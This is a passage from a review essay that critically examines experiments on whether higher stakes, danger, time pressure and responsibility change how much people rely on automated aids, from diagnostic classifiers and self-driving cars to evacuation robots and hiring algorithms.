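Johnson's main measure of overreliance is also broad, because it counts every wrong diagnosis a person made when the classifier was wrong, including those they would have made without advice. A narrower measure covers only cases in which the person had been right without advice and the classifier was wrong. The median participant kept the right answer in 42 per cent of these cases in the low-stakes group and 33 per cent in the raised-stakes group (p = 0.054). This difference is in the same direction as the one on the main measure, and is also on the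 edge of significance.

Johnson concludes that, under raised stakes, people deferred to wrong advice more the longer they deliberated. The figures suggest instead that longer deliberation stopped helping people resist wrong advice, but did not clearly do harm. In the low-stakes group, an extra standard deviation of decision time roughly tripled the odds that someone who had answered correctly on their own would resist wrong advice. In the raised-stakes group, the multiplier was about a third as large, or roughly one, so extra time made practically no difference.

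Participants also chose how long to spend on each decision, and they may have spent longer on the pictures they found hardest. The link between time and accuracy therefore doesn't show how making them think for longer would affect their accuracy.

The groups also had different accuracy targets. Participants could lose part of their bonus if their accuracy fell below 75 per cent in the low-stakes group or 90 per cent in the raised-stakes group. Over 40 pictures, a person in the low-stakes group could make ten mistakes and still earn the full £1.50, while a person in the raised-stakes group could make only four and still earn the full £4.50. Because the classifier made 12 mistakes, someone aiming for the full bonus had to catch at least two of them in the low-stakes group and at least eight in the raised-stakes group. The raised-stakes group therefore had a harder goal as well as more to lose,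 and the experiment can't separate these effects.

The larger bonus made only some mistakes more expensive. Johnson reduced the bonus proportionally as accuracy fell, down to a floor of 60 per cent accuracy for the low-stakes group and 75 per cent for the raised-stakes group. If the bonus reached zero at the floor, each mistake until then cost 25p in the low-stakes group and 75p in the raised-stakes group. But after 12 mistakes, a participant in the raised-stakes group would have no bonus left to lose, while one in the low-stakes group would still lose 25p for the next mistake.

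On the same assumption, a person who always followed the classifier would have earned £1 under low stakes and nothing under raised stakes. People in the raised-stakes group therefore had no financial reason to accept all the advice. They could have known this because they had practised on 20 pictures with the true diagnoses shown, and the classifier had been wrong on six. But Johnson arranged for the classifier's first six recommendations in the main task to be correct, which may have made it seem more accurate than it was.

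The disease story is ambiguous, as "higher stakes" was at the chemical plant, because a life-threatening disease makes it worse to miss a case and invasive treatment makes it worse to treat a healthy creature.

It is also unclear how strongly participants felt the difference in stakes. The median rating of the task's importance was 5 out of 5 in both groups, so higher stakes could hardly have raised it. Hoesterey and Onnasch had much better evidence that their participants noticed the danger.

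### Why the results might conflict

Johnson suggests that the Blockies were complex enough to leave people unsure of their own diagnoses, and that under pressure they deferred to the classifier, perhaps because doing so spread the responsibility. This could explain why the experiments conflict. When mistakes have worse consequences, people may look for the most certain answer they can get. They check the advice and rely on it less if a count, an instrument reading or a calculation can settle the matter, but may accept it if all they can do is look again at a confusing picture.

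McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, divide the management of automation errors into detecting, understanding and correcting them. A calculator can help with all three by showing that the recommended vehicle is wrong, why it is wrong and which vehicle is better. Looking at a Blocky again may make a person doubt the classifier's diagnosis without giving them a good reason to overrule it. As the invoice example showed, checking is worthwhile only if it catches enough errors.

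Some independent evidence suggests that people who doubt themselves rely more on advice. In the experiment reported in *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, people made a decision, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then received advice from an AI system. For each point lower their confidence was, they were 0.49 percentage points more likely to change their decision, or about 10 percentage points for a 20-point difference.

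Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. If higher stakes made such people less sure of themselves, they would accept more advice, and their decisions might improve. Greater deference is harmful only when the person would have done better than the aid.

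In a later experiment with unmanned vehicles, reported in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let participants choose how much information to see about the aid's advice. Participants chose the more transparent display on 41 per cent of missions, and more often on missions they found difficult, but higher decision risk did not affect their choice. Being able to choose did not make their use of the aid more accurate than a fixed display did. Higher stakes led people to pay for a calculator in the experiment by Loft and colleagues, but did not lead people to ask for more explanation in this one. Perhaps that is because explaining the advice does not settle whether it is right.

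Self-doubt can explain why people accept advice, but not why they accept more of it when mistakes cost more. That would require higher stakes to reduce people's confidence or make them more likely to act on their doubts. Johnson reports no ratings of participants' confidence in their own diagnoses, so the results can't show whether either happened. None of the experiments described here varied both the stakes and the availability of a conclusive check, so none tests the self-doubt explanation directly.

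Another difference between the experiments could explain the results about as well. In the experiments by Ezer, Fisk and Rogers, by Hoesterey and Onnasch, and by Loft and colleagues, each person faced both low-stakes and high-stakes decisions, so they could save effort on the former and spend it on the latter. In Johnson's experiment, each person faced only one level of stakes, so no one could shift effort this way. Sato and colleagues also compared separate groups, and found no overall effect. Higher stakes may therefore increase checking mainly when people can compare them with lower ones.

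In real work, a clerk who handles both small and large invoices is like Loft and colleagues' participants, and may well check the large ones more. A doctor whose cases are all serious is more like someone in Johnson's raised-stakes group, and telling her that every case matters would not help her decide where to focus.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by varying the stakes from one Blocky to the next and letting half of the participants pay for an accurate list of the creature's symptoms. If the effect of stakes depends on whether people can check the advice conclusively, higher stakes should reduce overreliance among participants who can buy the list and increase it among the rest. If it depends on having lower-stakes decisions for comparison, both groups should resist wrong advice better when the stakes are higher. Asking participants how confident they are before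 they see the advice would also show whether higher stakes make them doubt themselves.

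## Whether people take back control when danger rises

People can reject a machine's advice before anything happens, but when the machine carries out the task itself, they have to choose between letting it act and taking over, and a mistake may do harm before they can correct it. In experiments with delivery vehicles and simulated cars, people chose manual control more often when the situation was more dangerous. In a staged fire, though, every participant in the main experiment followed a guide robot, including those who had just watched it go to the wrong room.

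### Deliveries that put property or people at risk

In *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents*, Liehner, Brauner and colleagues (2021) asked 43 people, mostly young adults, to manage deliveries in a computer game. Each person made 108 decisions. For each decision, participants saw a picture of a forklift in a warehouse, a delivery vehicle in a city, or a hospital robot taking a liver to an operating room, then pressed one key to automate the delivery or another to have it done manually.

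Manual delivery always succeeded, but labour costs reduced the profit. Participants saw the machine's record as errors over the distance it had travelled, which corresponded to a success rate of 60, 80 or 100 per cent. The certain profit from manual delivery was within 10 per cent of the machine's average profit, so the two options differed little in expected profit. The picture also showed what an accident could harm. After each choice, participants saw the profit or loss and whether anyone had been hurt, and the screen kept a running count of injuries.

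| What an accident could harm | Deliveries automated |
|---|---|
| Only the machine | 64% |
| Other people's property | 73% |
| People | 36% |
| People and property | 42% |

People automated more when both the machine and other people's property were at risk than when only the machine was, so they did not simply automate less as accidents became more serious. They also automated slightly more when property was added to scenes with people.

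Liehner and colleagues report that participants relied on the machine significantly less when there was some risk to others than when there was none. This is true on average, since reliance averaged 50 per cent across the three conditions with such a risk and was 64 per cent with no risk. But in the property condition it rose to 73 per cent. Liehner and colleagues did not test the difference between 64 and 73 per cent on its own. The statistics they give for their other comparisons imply that it is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. The difference between the other two risk conditions, at 36 and 42 per cent, is only about 1.6 standard errors, and they found it was not significant.

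In interviews, participants said that damage to property was negligible and that they often took more risks when only property was in danger. This would explain why the threat to property did not reduce automation, but the experiment does not explain why automation increased. The scenes that threatened only property may have looked safe because so many others had people in them, but the scenes in which only the machine was at risk had no people either.

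The threat to people had a much larger effect, especially when the machine had made errors. When the machine had a perfect record, participants automated 83 per cent of deliveries with only people at risk and 80 per cent with both people and property at risk. The published averages imply that they automated about 97 per cent when no people were at risk, so the threat to people reduced automation by about 15 percentage points. When the machine had made errors, the same threat reduced automation by 36 points, from about 54 to 18 per cent.

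The comparison of expected costs roughly predicts this. With a perfect record, neither the machine nor manual delivery was expected to fail, so the severity of an accident should not have mattered. At 60 or 80 per cent reliability, the machine was much more dangerous than manual delivery, and each extra failure was worse if it caused an injury.

The remaining 15 points may reflect doubt about the record. Liehner and colleagues suggest that participants may not have taken past performance as a guarantee. That would be sensible, since a machine that has travelled a long way without an accident can still have one. A small chance of failure matters little if only a package could be lost, but it may be decisive if someone could be hurt.

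Liehner and colleagues also suggest that participants underrelied on the machine with the perfect record, because they automated only 89 per cent of its deliveries. But on every second trial, manual delivery paid 10 per cent more than the machine's expected profit, so someone who wanted only to maximise profit would have chosen it about half the time. If the payoffs worked as described, participants used the perfect machine more often than would have maximised profit.

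Participants may have used a simple rule instead of weighing profit against harm. The type of risk did not significantly affect how long they took to decide, but they averaged 3.4 seconds when the machine's record was perfect and about 5 seconds otherwise. Several said that no amount of money could justify injuring someone. A rule such as "if there are people, go manual unless the machine never fails" would produce much of this pattern. Such a rule could come from a moral objection to letting a machine endanger people or from a judgement about the size of the loss.

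The setting had a small effect. Participants automated 56 per cent of deliveries in the warehouse, 54 per cent in the city and 52 per cent in the hospital, although the rules were the same. They described the hospital as more fragile and said that small mistakes there could have dramatic consequences. Beliefs about severity can thus affect the choice to automate even when nothing else changes. The liver makes this conclusion less certain, because a patient was presumably waiting for it and a failed delivery could harm them even when the picture showed only the machine at risk.

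Participants were unpaid and nobody could really be hurt, so their choices may differ from those they would make at work. More importantly, manual delivery was always safe. The game can therefore show that people avoid a machine that is more dangerous than the alternative, but it can't show what they do when the machine is safer and the stakes rise.

### Taking the wheel in the rain

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 drivers in a simulator under conditions much like those of the driver caught in a downpour. The car had conditional automation, which steers, controls speed and watches the road for parts of a journey. The driver can do something else during those parts but must take over when necessary. The participants, who had little or no experience of automated driving, could watch YouTube on a tablet while the car drove 33 kilometres of motorway in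 about 15 minutes.

The first drive was sunny and smooth. The second had heavy rain, poor visibility and four slight swerves towards the lane marking. Ebinger and colleagues told participants that half their pay depended on how well they drove in the second drive, although everyone received the full amount.

Participants rated their trust eight times in each drive, and their average rating fell from 5.72 out of 7 in the first drive to 3.77 in the second. They took manual control an average of 3.32 times in the second drive, up from 1.32 in the first, and the share of time they spent looking at the tablet fell from 42 to 27 per cent. The takeover figures come from 34 drivers and the gaze figures from 33. All three changes were large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

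Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. Their results support this if risk includes both the probability of an error and the severity of its consequences. But the second drive changed both, so the results do not show that more severe consequences make people take the wheel.

Of the three changes, only the threat to pay clearly raised the cost of a mistake without changing how the car performed. Rain can affect both the likelihood and the severity of a crash. Ebinger and colleagues added the swerves to suggest that an accident was more likely. A driver whose car has drifted towards the next lane four times has a good reason to take over even if the consequences of a mistake are no worse than before.

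The timing of the trust ratings probably increased the measured effect of the swerves. Ebinger and colleagues asked for ratings 10 and 90 seconds after each swerve, so all eight ratings in the risky drive came shortly after one. Ratings from the calm stretches between swerves might have been higher.

The swerves could also explain the extra takeovers. Drivers took control two more times on average in the risky drive, as they would if they grabbed the wheel at half of the four swerves and otherwise behaved as before. Ebinger and colleagues report the number of takeovers, but not when they happened or how long they lasted. By that count, a driver who switched the automation off once and drove by hand for ten minutes took over less than one who briefly corrected the steering three times.

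In a third drive, with no financial threat or bad weather, the car twice swerved strongly into the middle lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by an average of 31 per cent in the group that experienced this early in the drive and 35 per cent in the group that experienced it late. Average trust had fallen by a similar amount, 34 per cent, between the first and second drives, so unreliable steering alone can reduce trust by about that much. But the swerves in the third drive were much more severe, so this does not prove that the slight swerves in the second drive caused the whole fall there.

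The risky drive also always came second. Ebinger and colleagues reply that people usually trust and rely on automation more as they use it, so the order should have made the effect smaller. Their own trust ratings support this, since trust grew over time when the car drove well. But the order could also have made the effect larger, if participants were bored with the videos by the second drive or more worried by the rain because they had just driven in sunshine. Reversing the order for half of the drivers would have tested these possibilities, but Ebinger and colleagues kept it fixed because collaborating researchers were studying other questions. The order is a smaller problem than the swerves, which would have had a similar effect in either drive.

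Researchers could isolate the effect of the cost of error by repeating the sunny drive and adding only the threat to drivers' pay. Until someone does this, the drivers' behaviour is better evidence that people notice signs of poor performance than that they take control because the stakes are high.

Ebinger and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. In a desk-based driving game, players took over more often in extreme situations, such as when there were burning cars or corpses on the road. In another experiment, people did not rely less on navigation suggestions in riskier situations.

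### When the alternative is another person

Danger may also lead people to choose a machine over another person. In 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course. Automated warning systems told one crew to descend and the other to climb. The first crew descended, but the second followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend too, and the planes collided. Pearson, Welk and colleagues (2016), in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, use the accident to show why it matters which source people believe when a machine and a person give conflicting advice.

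Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, studied such conflicts with a task called Convoy Leader. Forty participants chose a route for a military convoy, using guidance from a human aid and information from an automated map. Lyons and Stokes varied the routes' exposure to attack to create low-, moderate- and high-risk scenarios. Participants relied less on the human aid when risk was high, although they did not say they intended to rely on one source more than the other.

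Lyons and Stokes interpret this as a shift towards automation. However, Pearson and colleagues question whether the human aid's recommendations were consistent from one scenario to the next. If his advice was less convincing in the dangerous scenario, participants could have rejected it for that reason rather than because of the danger.

Pearson and colleagues then gave the convoy task to 126 students, who chose among three routes. The map showed earlier bomb attacks and enemy territory, and implicitly favoured the route with the fewest attacks and the least enemy territory. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a second route. Neither source recommended the third. Students did not choose one source's route significantly more often than the other's. Those who perceived more risk reported more trust in the officer, but perceived risk was unrelated to trust in the map.

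This does not directly contradict Lyons and Stokes, because Pearson and colleagues did not vary the danger. They had each student make a single decision and then asked how risky the situation seemed. Students who found it riskier may have differed from the rest in other ways, and their choice of route may have affected their answers. The map also left the decision to the student, and Pearson and colleagues acknowledge that it was "not true automation".

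*Leading the Convoy* compares these students with 29 members of US special operations forces. Significantly more of the soldiers chose the third route, which neither source recommended. Experience may therefore make people more willing to rely on their own judgement, although the soldiers were few and, on average, twice as old as the students. The soldiers also reportedly perceived less risk, but that comparison is doubtful because the students' average risk score (4.52, standard deviation 1.79) is identical to the score that Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016), in *In Automation We Trust?*, give for what appear to be the same students' general tendency to trust.

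### Following a robot out of a fire

The best-known evidence that people in danger may keep relying on a machine comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide each participant to a conference room. It guided half of the 26 participants in the main experiment badly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot, which a hidden researcher controlled, went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

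Participants did not know the purpose of the study. While they were in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants opened the door and saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed it instead of leaving through the doorway they had entered by, which was marked with exit signs.

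The result is strong evidence that people can still follow a machine after it has recently failed. If one in five people would refuse to follow the robot after seeing it fail, the chance that none of 13 such people refused would be only about 5 per cent.

The study by Robinette and colleagues is weaker evidence that danger made people follow the robot, because they did not run the same test in the same building without a fire. Georgia Tech contrasts the result with earlier simulations that had no realistic emergency, in which people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. But those participants may have behaved differently because they were using a simulation rather than because they felt safe.

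Following the robot was also not obviously a mistake. The smoke was in the hallway participants had come in through, so returning to the familiar door meant walking into the smoke. A person who had never seen the robot might sensibly have looked for an exit at the back. The follow-up tests give better evidence of overreliance. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave safely the way they had come in. Georgia Tech adds that furniture blocked the room and that some participants went towards it as the robot directed. However, these tests were exploratory, and the research had 42 volunteers in total, so few people can have been in each test.

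Participants may also have doubted that there was a fire. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers considered several explanations. Participants may have known that they were in no real danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought that they had to follow it to complete the experiment. In each case, they would have had little to lose by following the robot and need not have believed that it knew the way out. The researchers suspect that participants came to see the robot as an authority figure under time pressure.

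Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that people in emergencies tend to be tense and confused, and react to a robot without considering how well it performs. The results of the fire experiment, which he worked on, fit this description. But he also cites a simulated evacuation by Boukas and colleagues in which only about 12 per cent of evacuees followed a physical robot's guidance.

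A crowd seems to have a large effect on whether people follow a robot. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that people in the researchers' earlier simulations often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an emergency in which the robot's directions conflicted with the movement of computer-controlled people. Participants were more likely to follow the robot if it explained itself. In the staged fire, participants had no crowd to follow, so the robot was the most conspicuous source of guidance.

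A later preregistered study, *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, used virtual reality to repeat an evacuation that researchers had staged in a real building. After a fire alarm, a robot tried to lead people to a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of nearby, familiar ones. People's exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot were similar in both environments, which makes virtual reality useful for studying evacuations too dangerous or expensive to stage. The results do not show how people would behave in a real fire, because both versions were experiments.

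### Less time to judge

Emergencies usually raise the stakes and shorten the time available, and these can have opposite effects on whether someone should rely on automation. Suppose an office worker with five minutes to look around would choose a safe exit 95 per cent of the time, and a robot would do so 90 per cent of the time. She should find her own way, and the deadlier the fire, the more this matters. With only 30 seconds in thick smoke, she might choose a safe exit just 70 per cent of the time. If the robot is still right 90 per cent of the time, she should follow it, and a deadlier fire strengthens the case for doing so. But if she has just watched it go in circles and reckons it will be right only 60 per cent of the time, she should go alone even in the smoke.

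In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested the effect of time without changing the stakes. They asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, a judgement passport officers make. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

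Participants changed their answer on 17.7 per cent of pairs when they had two seconds to look, compared with 14.8 per cent when they had ten. Nearly all changes were towards the system's verdict. Hua and colleagues describe this as greater reliance under time pressure.

The increase seems to come mainly from people's own judgement getting worse. The published averages imply that participants' first answers were right about 63 per cent of the time after two seconds and 68 per cent after ten. They therefore disagreed with the system more often when they had less time, which gave them more opportunities to switch, as Hua and colleagues also point out. When they disagreed, they switched roughly 45 per cent of the time after two seconds and 42 per cent after ten, a much smaller difference than the headline result suggests.

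Confidence was more strongly associated with switching. Participants switched to the system's correct verdict on 30 per cent of pairs when their first answer was a guess, but on only 7 per cent when they had been sure. This fits the account that people decide whether to rely on automation by comparing their trust in it with their confidence in themselves.

The extra switching was useful because the system was accurate. With its help, participants' accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points, to 78 per cent, after two seconds and by about 12 points, to 80 per cent, after ten. They would have reached 92.3 per cent by always accepting the system's verdict, so overall they relied on it too little, even under the greatest time pressure.

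Hua and colleagues had also predicted that people with less time would accept more of the system's errors. They found no significant increase, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the test was weak. After participants saw a wrong verdict, their accuracy on those pairs fell by 44 per cent when they had two seconds and by 31 per cent when they had ten. The larger fall at two seconds is compatible with a harmful effect of time pressure that the test was too small to detect.

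The main result is not very secure either. In an earlier preregistered experiment with an easier set of faces, Hua and colleagues saw the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant. The stakes were low throughout both experiments. In the later one, participants could also take as long as they liked to answer after the photographs disappeared. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when they have less opportunity to gather evidence, which is only one part of having to act at once.

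Even so, it suggests why drivers and evacuees might respond differently to danger. Ebinger and colleagues' drivers had held a licence for 14 years on average, so they knew how to drive, and the rain lasted for the whole drive, so they had time to notice the swerves. The people in the staged fire heard an alarm and saw smoke in the hallway, and they probably knew little about the building.

The same driver could take back control at one point in a journey and leave it to the car at another. She may take the wheel during a long downpour because she has watched the car struggle and thinks she can do better. If a lorry jackknifes 40 metres ahead while the car is driving at 120 kilometres an hour, she will reach it in 1.2 seconds. The stakes are far higher, but she may leave the braking to the car because it has begun before she can decide.

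## Why harm to people and blame change the choice

If people see serious harm as just a larger loss, they should give a task to a person or a machine depending on which would do less harm on average, and the choice should matter more to them as the harm grows. If they see harm to people as different in kind from other losses, they may want a human in charge even when the machine is safer. In the delivery game by Liehner and colleagues, people automated much less when someone could be hurt. But the machine was never safer than manual delivery, so this result is expected under either view. To tell the two views apart, an experiment has to offer a machine that people know is safer.

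### Rejecting the better algorithm

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) gave 143 students at a German university such a choice. Each student imagined running a business and chose whether an algorithm or human experts would provide its service. The students knew that the algorithm succeeded 70 per cent of the time and the experts 60 per cent. Each student saw only one of six services and rated how serious the situation was from 0 to 10 before choosing.

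| Service | Average rating of gravity | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating MRI scans | 9.4 | 54% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 52% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 45% |
| Selecting recipes for cooking boxes | 7.9 | 61% |
| Matching people on a dating site | 6.3 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 76% |

Overall, 39 per cent of the students chose the experts. Choosing a human decision-maker over an algorithm known to perform at least as well is called algorithm aversion. In the three most serious scenarios, 51 per cent chose the algorithm, compared with 71 per cent in the other three.

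Filiz and colleagues found that people most often rejected the better option where failure would do the most damage, a result they call the "tragedy of algorithm aversion". They had expected the opposite, because they reasoned that people put more effort into important decisions and so would pay more attention to the success rates.

Aversion would do the most damage in serious scenarios even if it were equally common in all scenarios. Choosing the experts adds one failure in every ten tasks. If 1,000 businesses chose as these students did and each handled one task, aversion would add about 49 failures in the serious scenarios and 29 in the others. The 20 additional failures contribute to the damage, but it is greater mainly because a failure such as a missed tumour does much more harm than one such as a bland dinner.

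The difference between 51 and 71 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014), but the scenarios' gravity may not have caused it. The researchers compared the six scenarios in all ten possible groupings of three against three, and only this grouping gave a difference significant at the 5 per cent level. Someone who searched ten groupings could find a difference this strong by chance up to 14 per cent of the time. The researchers probably didn't choose the grouping through such a search, since *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021), a working paper from three months after the experiment, already used it.

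A bigger problem is that there were only six tasks. If they differed in how well they seemed to suit an algorithm for reasons unrelated to their seriousness, the three serious ones would all rank at the top or all at the bottom by chance one time in ten. Students also chose the algorithm more often in fields where automation is already common (68 per cent, against 53 per cent in other fields; p = 0.056).

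The students' own ratings of gravity don't solve this problem. For each extra point of gravity, the share who chose the algorithm was 3.9 percentage points lower. The serious scenarios scored about 2.5 points higher on average, which would account for a gap of about 10 percentage points, or half of the one observed. The rest may be due to chance, imprecise ratings, or other differences between the tasks. Filiz and colleagues argue that such differences don't affect their core result, because this analysis uses each student's rating regardless of scenario. But the ratings depended on the scenario, so the analysis can't separate the effect of gravity from that of other differences between, for example, a criminal file and a weather forecast. The researchers suggest a better test that varies gravity within one task, for example by comparing scans for life-threatening and for milder conditions.

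### What the students stood to lose

The students' pay did not depend on how serious the situation was. Each student received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded. A card drawn from a pack of ten determined success, and the pack held seven winning cards if the student had chosen the algorithm and six if the student had chosen the experts. Choosing the experts therefore cost a student 40 cents on average, whether the service was reading scans or picking recipes. The choice did not affect any real patient or defendant.

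The experiment varied a story about harm to other people while the chooser's own cost of error stayed the same. It shows that many people will give up 40 cents to have a human in charge of an imaginary clinic, but not what they would give up if their own money or safety were at risk. Filiz and colleagues presume that the result would hold if success paid more in the serious scenarios, since whether a student gets €4 or €8 probably matters little. They may be right about €8, which would raise the average cost of choosing the experts only to 80 cents. A payment of €400 would raise it to €40, and more students might then choose the algorithm.

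The pay was the same in every scenario, so it can't explain why students' choices differed. Something in the stories about scans, cars and criminal files made students more likely to choose the experts. If they had simply compared expected losses, greater harm would never have made the better algorithm less attractive.

That conclusion assumes that the two kinds of failure are equally bad. The students knew how often each party failed but not how badly. The algorithm failed 30 times in 100 and the experts 40 times, so the experts would do less harm if an algorithm's average failure were more than a third worse than a human's. A student who imagined that a human driver's failure meant arriving late and an autonomous car's failure meant hitting someone had a good reason to choose the driver. With a recipe, neither party can fail very badly. Students may therefore have weighed harm like any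 other bad outcome but disagreed with the experimenters about how severe it would be.

It is also unclear what the students meant by gravity. They rated the choice of recipes at 7.9, not far below the assessment of criminal files. Since they were playing businesspeople, some may have been thinking of lost customers rather than injury or prison.

### Individual cases, answerability and blame

If people do want a human in charge of serious decisions even when a machine would do less harm, there are at least three possible reasons. They may think a machine can't take account of a person's particular circumstances. They may believe a human should answer for serious harm. Or they may fear being blamed for leaving the decision to a machine.

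Research on consumers gives some support to the first explanation. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, and that making a task seem more objective increases both trust and use. They ran four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two online field studies with over 56,000. In *Let the Machine Decide*, they explain that consumers tend to think machines lack emotional and intuitive abilities. Whether consumers will use an algorithm also depends on how consequential the task seems and how familiar they are with the algorithm.

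Subjectivity does not explain the pattern among the German students, though. Three quarters of them chose the algorithm for matchmaking, which is surely more subjective than reading a scan. Filiz and colleagues also compared tasks that call for human skills such as empathy with tasks that don't, and 61 per cent chose the algorithm for both kinds of task. But a task can be objective and still depend on the individual. A patient may worry that a program trained on typical bodies will misread her scan, even though the scan either shows a tumour or doesn't.

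Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research showing that people prefer not to use algorithms for medical decisions, and prefer doctors who do not consult an algorithm before deciding. Wanting a human to answer for harm can't explain the second preference, because a doctor who consults an algorithm still makes the decision, and the patient can still hold her to account for it. Patients may simply regard her as less competent.

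Gogoll and Uhl (2018) found that people hesitate to delegate moral decisions to a machine. Moral decisions affect other people, often depend on individual circumstances, and invite blame when they go wrong, and any of these three could explain the hesitation. The finding is therefore not clear evidence that people object to machines in moral matters as such, though it is often read that way.

The evidence is mixed on whether the size of the harm matters. Filiz and colleagues cite a survey in which people were less willing to use algorithms to diagnose diseases or preselect job applicants than to check spelling or find a travel route. They also cite an experiment by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova in which an algorithm made errors such as wrongly denying someone a loan or a job contract. The size of the consequences had no effect on how strongly participants demanded that the algorithm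 be improved. People can demand the same repairs to two algorithms and still refuse to use one of them, so this result is not a failed replication of the students' choices. Neither the survey nor the experiment offered participants an algorithm that they knew was the better option.

Fear of blame is harder to test because it could make people either avoid a machine or use it. A manager may expect criticism for letting software decide who loses their job, but she may also be glad to say that the software decided. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, tested whether people use an algorithm to shift responsibility. They asked 288 people in Germany, mostly young professionals and graduate students, to imagine being an executive who had to predict the future performance of ten software engineers. For some participants, the predictions would determine promotions, and for others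 dismissals. Participants could make the predictions themselves or leave them to an algorithm that was, on average, about as accurate as they were.

Participants delegated to the algorithm 25 per cent of the time when the predictions led to dismissals and 21 per cent when they led to promotions. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with participants delegating dismissals anywhere from 5 percentage points less often than promotions to 14 points more often. Whether participants had seen the algorithm's errors mattered more. After ten practice rounds in which they could check its predictions against the true scores, 15 per cent delegated, compared with 30 per cent of those who had no practice.

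Maasland and Weißmüller conclude that people will not automatically use an algorithm to shift blame. This is fair, but participants in their experiment had little blame to shift, because the employees were invented and nobody could confront the participants about a dismissal. Some participants may also have delegated the decision to escape blame while others refused because they thought dismissing someone by algorithm was wrong, and these effects would have cancelled out.

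Researchers could tell the three explanations apart by changing one thing at a time in the imaginary clinic. If people prefer doctors because they think machines overlook individual differences, that preference should weaken when they are shown that the algorithm succeeds 70 per cent of the time for unusual patients as well as typical ones. If they want a human to answer for harm, it should weaken when a named doctor signs every result from the algorithm and accepts liability for it. If the preference disappears when people are guaranteed that nobody will learn who chose the algorithm, fear of blame is the likely cause. Each version should include both mild and life-threatening conditions to test why the preference grows with the harm.

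Comparing people who make a decision with people affected by it would also help show whether fear of blame matters, because a patient has no reason to fear blame for the clinic's choice. Filiz and colleagues cite an experiment by Utz, Wolfers and Göritz that made this comparison in three scenarios. The participants' role made a significant difference only when the decision was how to distribute ventilators to Covid-19 patients. Fear of blame may therefore matter in some life-and-death decisions without explaining people's general preference for human experts.

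### Telling people that they are responsible

Responsibility may also affect how carefully people use automation once they have it. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, Skitka distinguishes two errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not point it out. In a commission error, a person follows the automation's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

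In a simulated flight task, students often relied on an automated aid when it failed, even though they could check it by glancing at a gauge or map. They knew that these instruments were always right and that the aid sometimes made mistakes. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them. The aid was still useful overall, since students with it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

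In a second experiment, Skitka tried to reduce these errors. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.8 wrong instructions out of six. Those who were told that they must verify every instruction followed 3.3, which was not a reliable improvement. Those who also learned about omission and commission errors, and about people's tendency to over-rely on aids, followed 2.6. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages made no difference, and neither did adding a second crew member who shared responsibility for monitoring.

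Accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision, may work better than an order to verify. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier flight simulations by Skitka and Mosier, in which people held responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to rely on the automation uncritically. They also checked it more and made better decisions.

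Kupfer and colleagues did not find the same effect in personnel selection. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters and choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, a dashboard rated the applicants but overrated two and underrated one. Participants could find these errors only by opening pages with more detail about the applicants. One group received basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems make errors and that checking all the relevant information was essential. A third read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

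For the first job, the control group opened an average of 8.3 of the most relevant detail pages, the responsibility group 10.5 and the group warned about errors 15.2. Only the warned group differed significantly from the control group. With about 30 people in each group, however, the results don't rule out an effect of responsibility. They are compatible with the responsibility group making anywhere from about half to about twice as many page visits as the control group.

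Participants in the responsibility group said more often that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, but their clicks only weakly support that claim.

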